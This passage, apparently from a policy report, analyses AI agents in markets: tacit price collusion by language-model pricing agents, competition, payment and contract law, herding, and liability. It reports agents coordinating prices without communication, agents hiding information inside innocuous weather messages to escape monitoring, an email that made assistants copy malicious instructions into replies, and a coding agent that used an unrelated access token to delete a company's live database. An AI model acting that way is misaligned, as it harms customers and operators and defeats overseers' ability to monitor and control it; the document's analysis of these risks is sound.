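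Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it. The researchers inferred which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, and the software was not a language model. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun using generative AI pricing tools, but nobody has shown that those tools collude. The experiments give good reason to watch markets with a few sellers and public prices, but less reason to worry about markets with dozens of sellers.

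Agents can also divide up a market instead of raising the same price. In a 2024 experiment, language-model firms chose how much of several products to sell. Firms with a memory of earlier rounds came to specialise in different products, again without communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on this experiment and compares two remedies. A written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement. A separate system that looked for signs of coordination and imposed penalties reduced severe collusion from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent. However, a simulated enforcer has complete sales records for every firm, which no real authority has.

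### What competition law forbids

The CMA's blog post *AI and collusion* (March 2026) describes four ways pricing software can contribute to collusion. Rivals can agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 case. In hub-and-spoke collusion, they pass confidential information through a shared pricing tool. Their software can also react so predictably to competitors that it discourages price cuts. Lastly, advanced systems might learn to coordinate without anyone intending it.

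The main British prohibition, in Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, covers agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement but still normally requires some kind of contact. The poster sellers clearly broke this law. Businesses can also make contact through a shared tool. On 2 March, the CMA announced an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. But if the charger sellers' agents only read each other's public prices, Chapter I probably doesn't apply.

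The CMA's methods of finding evidence also work better against cartels than against agents that act independently. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. Its leniency policy, which reduces penalties for companies that confess, now covers the exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm. In the charger case, nobody has anything to confess, and an employee could read all of the agent's instructions and messages without finding a secret agreement.

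Even agents' messages may be misleading. The CMA cites research by Motwani and colleagues in which agents learned to hide sensitive information in an innocuous message about the weather. A company that kept all its agents' messages to prove its good conduct might therefore be storing evidence of collusion without recognising it.

The CMA can also use a market investigation, which does not depend on an agreement, to consider whether features of a market harm competition and order changes. For example, it could limit how often the charger sellers' agents change their prices. This would make matching slower and price cuts more rewarding, but it would also delay cuts that the sellers wanted to make anyway. An investigation can normally take up to 18 months, by which time the sellers may have replaced their agents more than once. The CMA also can't use an investigation to punish the sellers for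 past prices.

High prices alone would not be enough evidence of collusion. If the cost of a charger rose from £8 to £10, both agents might raise their prices on the same day without colluding. The CMA would need to know the sellers' costs, how their agents responded to past price cuts and whether other sellers could enter the market. It says it already screens markets for algorithmic collusion, but screening can only identify markets that need further investigation.

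Companies can do some of this work beforehand. The CMA suggests testing how a pricing agent responds to differently worded prompts, which fits what Fish and colleagues found. It also suggests adding explicit constraints against collusion, but these may achieve little, given the result in *Institutional AI*, and a company shouldn't treat one sentence in a prompt as a safeguard. Testing the agent against a simulated competitor that cuts its price would be more informative.

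Lawyers debated a similar problem in the 1960s. In 1962, the American scholar Donald Turner argued that courts couldn't sensibly order companies to ignore how their rivals would respond to a price cut. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that companies that keep prices high by mutual understanding have in effect agreed to do so. Turner's point still applies. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while less skilled managers favoured undercutting. A law against considering retaliation would therefore forbid the charger agents to do something capable managers do.

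Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit pricing algorithms that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. Turner didn't have this option, because an authority can't rerun a manager's decision with a different competitor the way it can rerun an algorithm. The proposal would be easiest to apply to a program with fixed rules. A language model may give different answers on different days, so an authority would have to decide how often the model must retaliate against low prices before the company using it has broken the law.

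According to the law firm Bristows, some authorities already ask whether a company could have foreseen that its AI would harm competition. The published experiments make it harder for companies to claim ignorance. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, telling companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But even if a company foresaw a high price, that price is illegal only if the law already forbids the conduct that produced it.

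### American state laws on pricing algorithms

Several American states have concentrated on shared pricing tools. The best-known dispute concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A New York law in force since December 2025 restricts such software for residential rents. It covers tools that collect data from two or more landlords, analyse it and recommend rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows those recommendations is treated as having agreed not to compete, so prosecutors don't need evidence that the landlords talked to each other.

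California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and doesn't have to rule out that the companies acted independently.

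If both charger sellers built their agents on the same language model and let them read each other's prices, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm under California law. That would not make their prices illegal, because the sellers neither conspired nor coerced anyone. The table applies each law to their case.

| Law | Does it forbid the £12 prices? | What evidence would matter | Who could act |
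|---|---|---|---|
| UK Competition Act, Chapter I | Probably not, without contact or a shared source of confidential data | Messages, data passed to the agents, contracts with a pricing firm | The CMA, or customers who sue |
| UK market investigation | It bans nothing in advance, but can lead to an order to change | Costs, margins and responses to price cuts | The CMA |
| California's AB 325 | No, without a conspiracy or coercion | A common tool and facts that make a conspiracy plausible | State prosecutors, or customers who sue |
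| New York's rent law | No, because it covers only housing | Landlords' use of a tool that pools their data | The state attorney general |

A market investigation best fits the case of the charger sellers, but it is the slowest of these tools to start and finish. The state laws could still matter a great deal if many companies buy their agents from a few suppliers that pool their customers' data.

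### Conflicting goals and failed coordination

Agents with conflicting goals can produce strange results from simple rules. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering a book about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's software charged 1.270589 times the first one's price. Together, these rules raised the price by about 27 per cent each time both programs updated. It reached more than $23 million before somebody intervened. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise. The charger sellers' pricing is much harder to prevent because their prices look normal throughout.

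Miscoordination can occur even when both sides want the same result. Suppose the battery buyer's agent may pay only after the supplier confirms a delivery date, and the supplier's agent may confirm a date only after it receives payment. Each rule protects its company from an unreliable partner, but together they block the order. The agents may exchange messages all weekend while the factory runs out of batteries. Either firm could avoid this by having its agent refer the order to a person after a certain number of messages or hours.

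Microsoft researchers studied a larger market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation in which customers' agents search for businesses, ask the businesses' agents questions, negotiate and pay. Using invented customers and businesses, the researchers measured how much customers gained from their purchases. The best models came close to the greatest possible gain, but only when the search tool gave them ideal options, and they did much worse as the market grew.

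Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A customer whose agent accepts the first adequate offer might not notice, since the purchase fits the mandate. But if most customers use such agents, businesses will have good reason to invest in faster replies instead of better products. Deployers could reduce this bias by making purchasing agents wait for several offers and compare them together.

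The simulation is evidence that a market of agents can reward the wrong thing, but it can't show how much customers would lose in practice. Real businesses have reputations and returning customers, and the researchers tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

Sellers and online platforms might also exploit such weaknesses together without planning to. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of shopping agents. For example, a platform might learn which position on a page attracts agents, while a seller learns which product descriptions do. Each strategy makes the other more profitable, at the customer's expense. Rules aimed at competitors would not cover this, because a platform and a seller on it may not compete.

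### Errors that spread from agent to agent

Suppose 20 factories each buy 500 batteries a month from the same manufacturer, which can make 12,000 a month. A market-research agent misreads a notice about one discontinued battery and reports a coming shortage of all batteries. Each factory's purchasing agent sensibly orders an extra month's supply. The manufacturer now has orders for 20,000 batteries and can't fill them, so the shortage has become real. The research agent may treat the rush of orders as confirmation of its report.

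The purchasing agents could try to check the report by asking three suppliers' agents. If all three had read the same report, their confirmations would amount to only one piece of evidence. Agents could avoid double counting by passing on the original source and date with each claim. This works only if every agent keeps that information, and a language model may leave it out when summarising a message.

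Ordinary mistakes accumulate in long chains of agents. If ten agents in a row each passed on a figure correctly 99 per cent of the time, it would arrive intact about 90 per cent of the time. A person who checked only the last agent's work might miss the error, because that agent could have copied its input perfectly.

Attackers can deliberately make errors spread between agents. In 2024, researchers built an email that caused AI email assistants to copy its malicious instructions into their replies, and those replies could then affect the assistants that received them. This was a controlled demonstration with particular assistants, but it showed that a company's own precautions may not be enough if its trusted partners' agents pass on malicious instructions.

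Correcting an error can be harder than spotting it. The research company may fix its report within an hour but not know which agents have used it or which other agents they have told. A toaster maker can often recall a faulty model by contacting the shops that bought it. A similar recall for information would require agents to record where they sent each important claim, and recipients to accept corrections automatically. Attackers could then send false corrections, so recipients would also have to check the sender's identity.

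### Many agents reacting alike

Suppose 20 investment funds each use an agent that sells a certain share if its price falls by 5 per cent, a common way to limit losses. Each fund's sale lowers the price by another 0.5 percentage points. If bad news causes a 5 per cent fall, all 20 agents sell, and the total fall reaches 15 per cent.

The result is different if the funds use different limits, from 5 per cent for the first to 24 per cent for the last. The bad news then causes only the first fund to sell, which brings the total fall to 5.5 per cent, below the second fund's limit of 6 per cent. But different limits don't always prevent a chain of sales. If each sale lowered the price by one percentage point, the first sale would trigger the second, and so on until all 20 funds had sold. The sales would still come one after another, giving buyers some time to step in.

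The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in 2025 that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. Using the same few models might make this more likely, although firms that share a model can still give it different instructions. The order limits that each trading firm must have would not prevent firms from acting alike if no firm's order is unusually large.

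Bank deposits could move in the same way. An agent that looks for the best savings rate, or leaves a bank after worrying news, may be doing what its owner wants. If 500,000 customers of one bank had such agents and each agent moved £4,000, the bank would lose £2 billion in deposits, perhaps within an hour. Even without agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023. Agents could make withdrawals faster still and involve customers who would never have read the news.

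### What the Bank of England proposes

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee monitors risks to the whole British financial system. In March, it found that firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that posed a systemic risk, but thought the risk might grow quickly, according to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The committee asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. The Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

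The Committee's concern had grown by November. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". Committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, which is how easily investors can buy or sell without moving the price much (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Committee still thinks firms make only limited use of agents in the most important financial functions, and it wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

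The Bank and the FCA published a survey in October that covered how much autonomy firms give their agents. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set limits, 22 per cent reported conditional autonomy and 2 per cent reported broad autonomy. These figures count firms and don't show how much money the agents control, so one large fund with broadly autonomous agents could matter more than dozens of small lenders.

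The Bank has not yet proposed detailed rules. In her June speech, Breeden suggested studying market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. During the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a circuit breaker stopped the fall of the main share futures contract by automatically pausing trading for five seconds. But China suspended its market-wide breaker within days of introducing it in January 2016, after it had halted trading twice and seemed to encourage investors to sell before the next halt. Agents that know the threshold for a halt might rush to sell in the same way.

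An exchange can halt trading without proving that any agent misbehaved, because it only has to observe how far the price has fallen. This is the main advantage of trading halts over competition law. There is no equivalent for deposits that customers' agents move between banks. A bank that suddenly stopped withdrawals would frighten its remaining customers, although the Bank of England could lend it money to keep paying them out.

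Breeden also raised the possibility of including public policy aims in agents' objectives. An instruction such as "do not destabilise the market" would be hard for one fund's agent to apply. Its own sale lowers the price by only 0.5 percentage points, so it could correctly conclude that that sale is harmless, and the other 19 agents could conclude the same about theirs. To prevent the larger fall, some agents would have to keep shares that their owners wanted to sell. A fund's clients might reasonably object to paying to stabilise other people's investments.

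*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests another kind of kill switch. Withdrawing an agent's access to networks such as Visa or SWIFT could stop it from acting on a large scale. This might work against an agent that was stealing money, but it would not stop the charger sellers' agents, which only set prices. Cutting off thousands of customers' agents during a banking panic could also stop those agents from paying rent and wages.

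The Bank is trying to learn more before it chooses. In Project Logos, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank on simulated markets in which AI agents act as portfolio managers. The researchers want to know which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many investors follow the same course. For example, if similar instructions turn out to cause more herding than a shared model does, requiring funds to use models from different developers would do little to prevent it.

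A simulation can also test remedies that would be too risky to try on a real market, but its agents may behave differently when real money and unfamiliar competitors are involved. Supervisors would need to compare the results with records of what firms' agents do in practice. Those records would have to come from many firms at once, because one fund's log would not show that 19 others were about to sell.

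## Contracts and payments made by agents

Suppose the purchasing agent and the sales agent agree on 500 batteries at £39.50 without anyone at either company reading the messages. If the price falls the next morning and the buyer wants to cancel, it is unlikely to succeed by arguing that no person agreed to the deal. American statutes rule out that argument, and English and European courts would probably reject it too. Mistakes by agents cause harder disputes, partly because a company may have a good claim against the supplier but none against its bank, or the reverse.

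### American law on electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute from 1999. Every American state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Section 14, which the Massachusetts General Court enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar effect if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

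Section 14 is based on the idea that the intention a contract needs comes from how people program and use the machine. This fits software that reorders stock when it falls below a set level, because somebody chose the level. It fits less well for a language model that bargains in its own words, but the company still chose to let it bargain. Section 14 removes only the objection that no person took part, so a court can still undo the deal for fraud or mistake.

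The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, which follows Section 10 of the model text, lets an individual cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. This applies only if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if they report it promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. The rule could help a shopper who types 50 instead of 5 into a seller's system, but probably not one whose own agent orders 50 by mistake, because it covers errors "made by the individual".

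Another part of section 10 could help with the repeated battery order, where each company's log was accurate but the supplier delivered twice. If the companies had agreed to check order references for duplicates but only the buyer did, the buyer could probably avoid the second order. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake would apply.

### Unexpected actions under the UNCITRAL Model Law

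The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. Like the American statute, it prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. It also expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", which includes agents built on language models.

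Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines whose action it was. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. In the guide, UNCITRAL suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the battery order, all three point to the buyer, although a software company may run the agent on its own servers. The buyer's claims against that company are a separate matter.

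Article 8 would let the buyer escape some unexpected orders. The supplier could not rely on the agent's action if both of these conditions were met:

- the buyer could not reasonably have expected the action
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

If a company that always buys 500 batteries suddenly orders 50,000, both conditions may well be met. An order for 550 would probably bind the buyer, because the supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

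The first condition becomes harder to meet as people learn how often agents go wrong. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which agents shopping for phones substantially exceeded the user's maximum budget 10 per cent of the time, and nearly 20 per cent when the budget was mid-range. A buyer who knew these results could hardly claim that a moderate overspend was unforeseeable. Article 8 is also optional. Some people who helped prepare the Model Law thought it unnecessary, and possibly undesirable if it interfered with countries' existing rules on mistake.

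The battery companies could sign a framework contract without waiting for legislation. It would state which agents can place orders, up to what price, and how long either side has to cancel an obvious error. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not adopted the May draft. Terms agreed in advance work best between regular trading partners. An agent that finds a new supplier at midnight would have to accept the supplier's terms or wait.

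### Authority and mistake in Europe

*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) finds that EU law only partly covers contracts made by AI agents. The E-Commerce Directive requires member states to allow electronic contracts and regulates some steps in online ordering, but it has no general rule for attributing an autonomous system's messages to a person or company. National courts can usually attribute them to the company that deployed the system, but the consequences of an error vary between countries.

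The other gap they identify concerns agents that exceed their authority. Under German law, a company's internal limits on what its managing director may sign generally don't affect outsiders, who can't see them. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same rule to AI agents. An order that exceeded a secret spending limit would still bind the company, unless the supplier knew or should have known of the limit. This division of risk seems fair, since the company can test its agent and install a runtime check, and the supplier can't.

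They propose two protections for the company. Legislators would list transactions that no agent may conclude or that need extra safeguards, such as selling core assets or making commitments above perhaps €1 million. A "traffic light" would show people what an agent is authorised to do, and machine-readable certificates would give other agents the same information. The certificates could help a small firm whose agent wasted €50,000, but the list would not.

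Hacker and Holweg illustrate the traffic light with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misleading information about bereavement fares. A certificate could have shown the customer that the chatbot had no authority to grant discounts, making any promise of a discount void. But the customer won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't depend on a valid promise. A warning would have weakened that claim by making it less reasonable to trust the chatbot, but a small coloured symbol might not have been enough to defeat it.

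English law has a rule for mistakes that the other party to a contract knows about. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when it meant per piece, and the court refused to let the buyer take advantage of the mistake. The law firm Browne Jacobson points out that the rule is difficult to apply to autonomous systems, because somebody's knowledge has to be attributed to the software.

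In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when a program makes a contract. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price, using a fallback price that its programmer had set. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the program could only follow his instructions, and found that he had not set the price to exploit a mistake. A language model can accept an offer that no programmer considered, so a court would need another test, perhaps what the company knew about how its agent usually behaved or what a reasonable person reading the messages would have noticed.

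### Authorised and unauthorised payments

A contract determines what the buyer owes the supplier. Whether the buyer's bank must refund a payment depends mainly on whether the payment was authorised.

| Law | When a payment counts as authorised | Customer's usual share of an unauthorised loss |
|---|---|---|
| UK Payment Services Regulations 2017 | The payer consented to the payment, or to a series that includes it, by a procedure agreed with the bank | Up to £35, or all of it after fraud or gross negligence |
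| EU Payment Services Directive (PSD2) | Largely the same test | Up to €50, with similar exceptions |
| US Regulation E, for consumers' electronic transfers | The consumer made it, gave actual authority for it or benefited from it | $50 if reported quickly, and more after a delay |
| US Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A, for business transfers | The customer is responsible under agency law, or the bank verified the order by an agreed and commercially reasonable procedure | Usually none |

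These rules work well when a thief steals a card or a customer pays a bill, but less well when an agent with valid credentials misreads its instructions. Suppose a customer tells an agent to renew their home insurance, and it buys a second policy for £600 from another insurer. The customer consented to the agent making payments but never wanted this one. The bank receives the correct credentials and cannot tell that the agent misunderstood.

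In Britain, the bank would argue that the customer agreed to a procedure and the agent followed it. The customer would reply that their consent to one renewal did not cover a different policy. If the customer had shared a password with the agent, the bank might also argue that this was gross negligence, which could leave the customer liable for the whole loss even if the payment was unauthorised.

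Regulation E is harsher on consumers in one respect. If a consumer gives another person a card or code, that person's transfers generally count as authorised, even if they exceed what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. It is unclear whether this rule applies to an AI agent, which isn't a person. If it doesn't, the bank may still argue that the consumer benefited from the transfer, since the second policy provides some cover.

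UK and EU law also have a refund right that partly suits payments made by agents. When a payment goes through the seller, as card payments do, the payer can sometimes get a refund if they authorised it without specifying the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. The rule suits bookings with hotels and car hire firms that add charges later. With an agent, the customer may have specified only a budget while the agent approved an exact price, and it is uncertain whether the customer's instruction or the agent's approval counts.

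### What British authorities proposed in 2026

In March, the FCA promised to consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments" (Payment Expert, 2026). By October, it was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Albu reports that in its November guidance, the FCA warned that agents can make consumers' protections less clear. These steps have not yet changed who pays for a mistaken purchase.

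HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, could propose changes to the law. It asked in its *Modernising payment services consultation* how standards on consent and authentication, and liability for unauthorised payments, should adapt to agents, according to the law firm Linklaters. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Freshfields, and the rules have not changed.

Breeden, the Bank of England deputy governor who doubted that people could approve every action, also asked how to settle disputes over erroneous or fraudulent transactions. Pinsent Masons, a law firm and not a regulator, suggests one answer in *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*. If a user gave an agent £100 a month, those settling a dispute would first check whether the user had authorised the agent to spend within that budget, and then whether each payment was within it.

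If the agent had already spent £90, a further £15 payment would be unauthorised under this test. But the bank can only be expected to block the payment if it knows the budget and everything the agent has already spent, including through other banks. The test also does not help the customer with two insurance policies if the second was within the budget. Including the purpose in the authorisation would help only if the bank could check that the payment matched it.

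Authentication is a more practical problem. British rules often require two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have and something they are, such as a fingerprint. An agent can't provide a fingerprint, and asking the customer for one each time would mean they had to approve every purchase. Pinsent Masons suggests the customer could authenticate once and give the agent a token limited by time and scope. This resembles a signed mandate, but the law would also need to settle who pays when the agent uses a valid token badly.

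### Three versions of the battery purchase

The table below applies English and Massachusetts law to three things that could go wrong. It assumes that both companies are in the same place, the agent pays by bank transfer, and the companies have no special agreement about errors. Courts have decided few cases like these, so the answers are predictions from existing law.

| What goes wrong | Contract in England | Contract in Massachusetts | Can the buyer recover the money from its bank? | Who bears the loss |
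|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays £44 against a £40 limit | Binding, unless the supplier knew or should have known of the limit | Largely the same | Only if the bank had agreed to enforce the limit | Usually the buyer |
| The agent buys the wrong battery within its limits | Binding | Binding, with slightly wider exceptions | No | The buyer |
| The supplier's agent misleads it | Exists, but the buyer can usually cancel | Exists, but the buyer can usually cancel | Probably not | The supplier, if it can pay |

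**Exceeding the price limit.** At £44 each, 500 batteries cost £22,000, which is £2,000 more than the mandate allows. If the supplier never saw the limit and £44 is a plausible price, the company is probably bound in both places. If the company's agent showed the supplier the signed mandate, the supplier could not reasonably believe the agent had authority to pay £44. The company must still object quickly, because a court may treat keeping and using the batteries as acceptance.

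Telling the bank about the limit can also shift the loss to the bank. Under Article 4A, a bank may have to refund a payment that violates a customer's written instruction, although it can refuse instructions it hasn't agreed to. In Britain, the company could agree a spending limit with its bank and argue that it never consented to payments above that limit. The company can't make either argument if the limit appears only in the agent's instructions.

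Suppose an agent orders 500 batteries at £39.50 each, but they don't fit the company's products. The supplier delivers exactly what the agent ordered. English courts don't normally release a buyer from a contract because it was mistaken about whether the goods suited its needs. American courts are somewhat readier to do so, for example if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, but £19,750 of unwanted stock would rarely qualify. If the supplier accepts returns for a 15 per cent fee, the mistake costs the company £2,962.50.

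The company would have a better claim if its agent had described the product and asked the supplier to choose a suitable battery. The law in both England and Massachusetts implies a promise that goods will suit a purpose the buyer has made known, if the buyer reasonably relies on the seller's skill. Having an agent state what the batteries are for is therefore safer than having it order by part number alone.

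**Being misled by the supplier's agent.** Suppose the sales agent says that the batteries survive 1,000 charges, but they survive only 400. The supplier would struggle to disown a message from its sales agent. Under English law the company could usually cancel the contract for misrepresentation. It could also claim damages unless the supplier proved it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, which may be hard if nobody at the supplier knew the agent had made it. In Massachusetts the statement could count as a warranty, a promise the supplier must honour even if it was not at fault.

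The supplier might point out that the purchasing agent accepted a term stating that only the supplier's printed specification counts. English courts can reject such a term if it is unreasonable. The company would also need the messages to prove what the sales agent claimed.

The bank probably owes nothing because the battery buyer authorised the payment, even though it relied on false information. Britain makes banks reimburse many fraud victims who were tricked into sending money, but the scheme covers only consumers, charities and very small businesses, and it excludes ordinary disputes with suppliers. Pinsent Masons expects the scheme will need to be extended to cases where a fraudster manipulates an agent instead of a person. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the buyer may not recover its £19,750 even if it wins in court.

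### Consumer disclosures read by an agent

If a person had bought the batteries for their own use, consumer law would add protections. In Britain and the EU, an online seller must give certain information before the sale, label the order button so that the cost is clear, and usually let the consumer cancel within 14 days. These duties are designed for a person who reads the page and presses the button. But consumers may soon let agents do everything from searching for products to forming the contract, according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026).

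Agents could make some disclosures more useful. Few people read 40 pages of terms for a phone contract, but an agent can read them in seconds and reject a seller that charges a large cancellation fee. But a seller may meet its duty to disclose even if the information never reaches the consumer. Under section 15 of the American uniform act, an electronic record can count as received even if no individual knows it has arrived.

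British law also protects consumers from surprises in the small print. A court can't assess whether a price is fair if the term setting it was transparent and prominent enough for an average consumer to notice. This test concerns a human reader, so a seller should fail if it argues that a fee on page 37 was prominent because an agent would notice it as easily as one on page 1. But sellers that expect mostly agents would then have to design their pages for human readers, even though few humans would visit.

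Cooling-off rights work quite well for goods, because the 14 days usually start when the goods arrive and the consumer can see them. For services, the 14 days start when the contract is made. If an agent takes out a subscription on 1 December and the consumer first notices it on a card statement on 20 December, the right to cancel has normally expired. The right does not cover hotel bookings for specific dates, so it would not help the user whose agent booked an unexpectedly expensive room in New York. The United States has no general federal right to cancel an online purchase.

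An agent might also give up its user's right to cancel. A British consumer who wants digital content immediately can agree to lose that right once the download starts. An agent told to get a film tonight would have good reason to agree, and its user might never learn that there was a choice. Requiring the user's own consent for that step would protect them but add one approval request.

Pinsent Masons thinks new rules may require that consumers be told the terms of any deal an agent makes for them, and may let them pause or cap the agent. The cancellation period could start when the consumer receives that notice. Sellers would face more uncertainty, particularly if agents learned to order five coats, compare them and return four. According to Hacker and Holweg, the European Law Institute's 2025 rules on digital assistants follow a similar principle: a consumer is generally bound by what their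 assistant does, but consumer protection must remain effective.

The consumer also needs information about the agent itself. TLT's *Agentic AI* interprets the CMA's guidance as covering how much of the market an agent searches, how it ranks results, and whether commercial relationships influence the results. An agent that compares only sellers who pay its provider a commission may miss a cheaper phone elsewhere, even if it reads every term those sellers publish.

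## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

An agent can harm people who have no contract with the company that runs it. In late April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent was a Cursor product running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a problem with a credential, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. A rental business that lost bookings as a result might seek compensation from PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or the cloud provider, and each could blame another.

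### Fault, strict and vicarious liability

Under fault-based liability, the victim must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness, but the victim usually has to prove something else, such as a defect in a product. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong. For example, an employer must usually pay if its delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist.

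Suppose an energy company buys an agent from a software developer and gives it to customers to manage their home batteries. One night the agent raises a battery's charging limit to use cheap electricity. The battery catches fire and does £80,000 of damage to a neighbour's house. The table shows how each kind of liability would usually apply.

| | Fault | Strict | Vicarious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | If it tested the agent carelessly or hid a known weakness | If the law treats the agent as a product and it was defective | For its employees' wrongs, but not the agent's |
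| Deployer (the energy company) | If it set careless limits or ignored alarms | Usually only if it sold the agent under its own brand or substantially changed it | For its employees' wrongs, but not the agent's |
| User (the homeowner) | If they ignored a clear warning | Normally none | Normally none |

Vicarious liability does little to help the neighbour because an AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't commit a legal wrong for which someone else could be liable. Legislators could change this, but courts would then need a test for when an agent has done wrong. They could ask whether a careful employee would have done the same thing. That test would work in the PocketOS case, since few careful employees would delete a storage volume to fix a login problem.

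The comparison with employees is less helpful when agents fail in ways that people don't. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent imitates causal reasoning and may confuse correlation with cause. It may also tolerate more or less risk than the firm that uses it.

To sue for negligence, the neighbour must find out which company was careless, without access to any company's records. The policy institute interface adds that when an agent's decisions are unpredictable, it is hard to show that anyone could have prevented the harm.

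### What British regulators expect of deployers

Britain's four digital regulators have focused on the deployer. They wrote in a joint statement issued through the DRCF on 30 October that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* takes this quotation from a report by CIO, a technology publication. The regulators also said that existing law on competition, consumer protection, data protection, online safety, financial services, payments and cyber security applies to personal agents.

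On 16 November, they sent a joint letter to the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the Minister for AI. They described personal agents as a step change in how people use AI and welcomed some uses, such as saving consumers money on everyday purchases. But they questioned how well the public understands agents and complained that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

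KBY Technologies compares two published accounts of the letter. According to these, the regulators expect firms to:

- meet their legal obligations before launch, and check whether they need authorisation or registration
- assess the risks and put safeguards in place, particularly against fraud and scams, unexpected sharing of personal data, and misleading recommendations, decisions or information
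- leave users in control, with a clear understanding of the risks specific to agents
- avoid undermining the operational resilience of the systems their agents connect to
- assess later changes to a product against the same requirements, and keep talking to regulators after launch.

Companies such as banks and telecoms firms that make commercial deals with agent providers should also approach the regulators early. They still have duties to customers who act through an agent. The regulators said they would not hesitate to use their powers.

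In the letter, the regulators said only that autonomy does not reduce responsibilities the deployer already had. KBY Technologies goes too far when it interprets this as moving liability to the deployer. A developer can also be responsible. The two documents do not give victims a new right to compensation. If a regulator fined the energy company, the neighbour would not receive the money. People can claim compensation for breaches of data protection law, and bank customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but the neighbour would probably have to sue for negligence.

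Loosemore also points out that ministers have not published a position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens. He thinks the rules for shopping agents shouldn't simply be extended to them. If an agent files a mistaken benefits claim, the claimant could lose rent money while the department and the agent's provider argue over whose error it was.

### Regulated firms and unexpected acts

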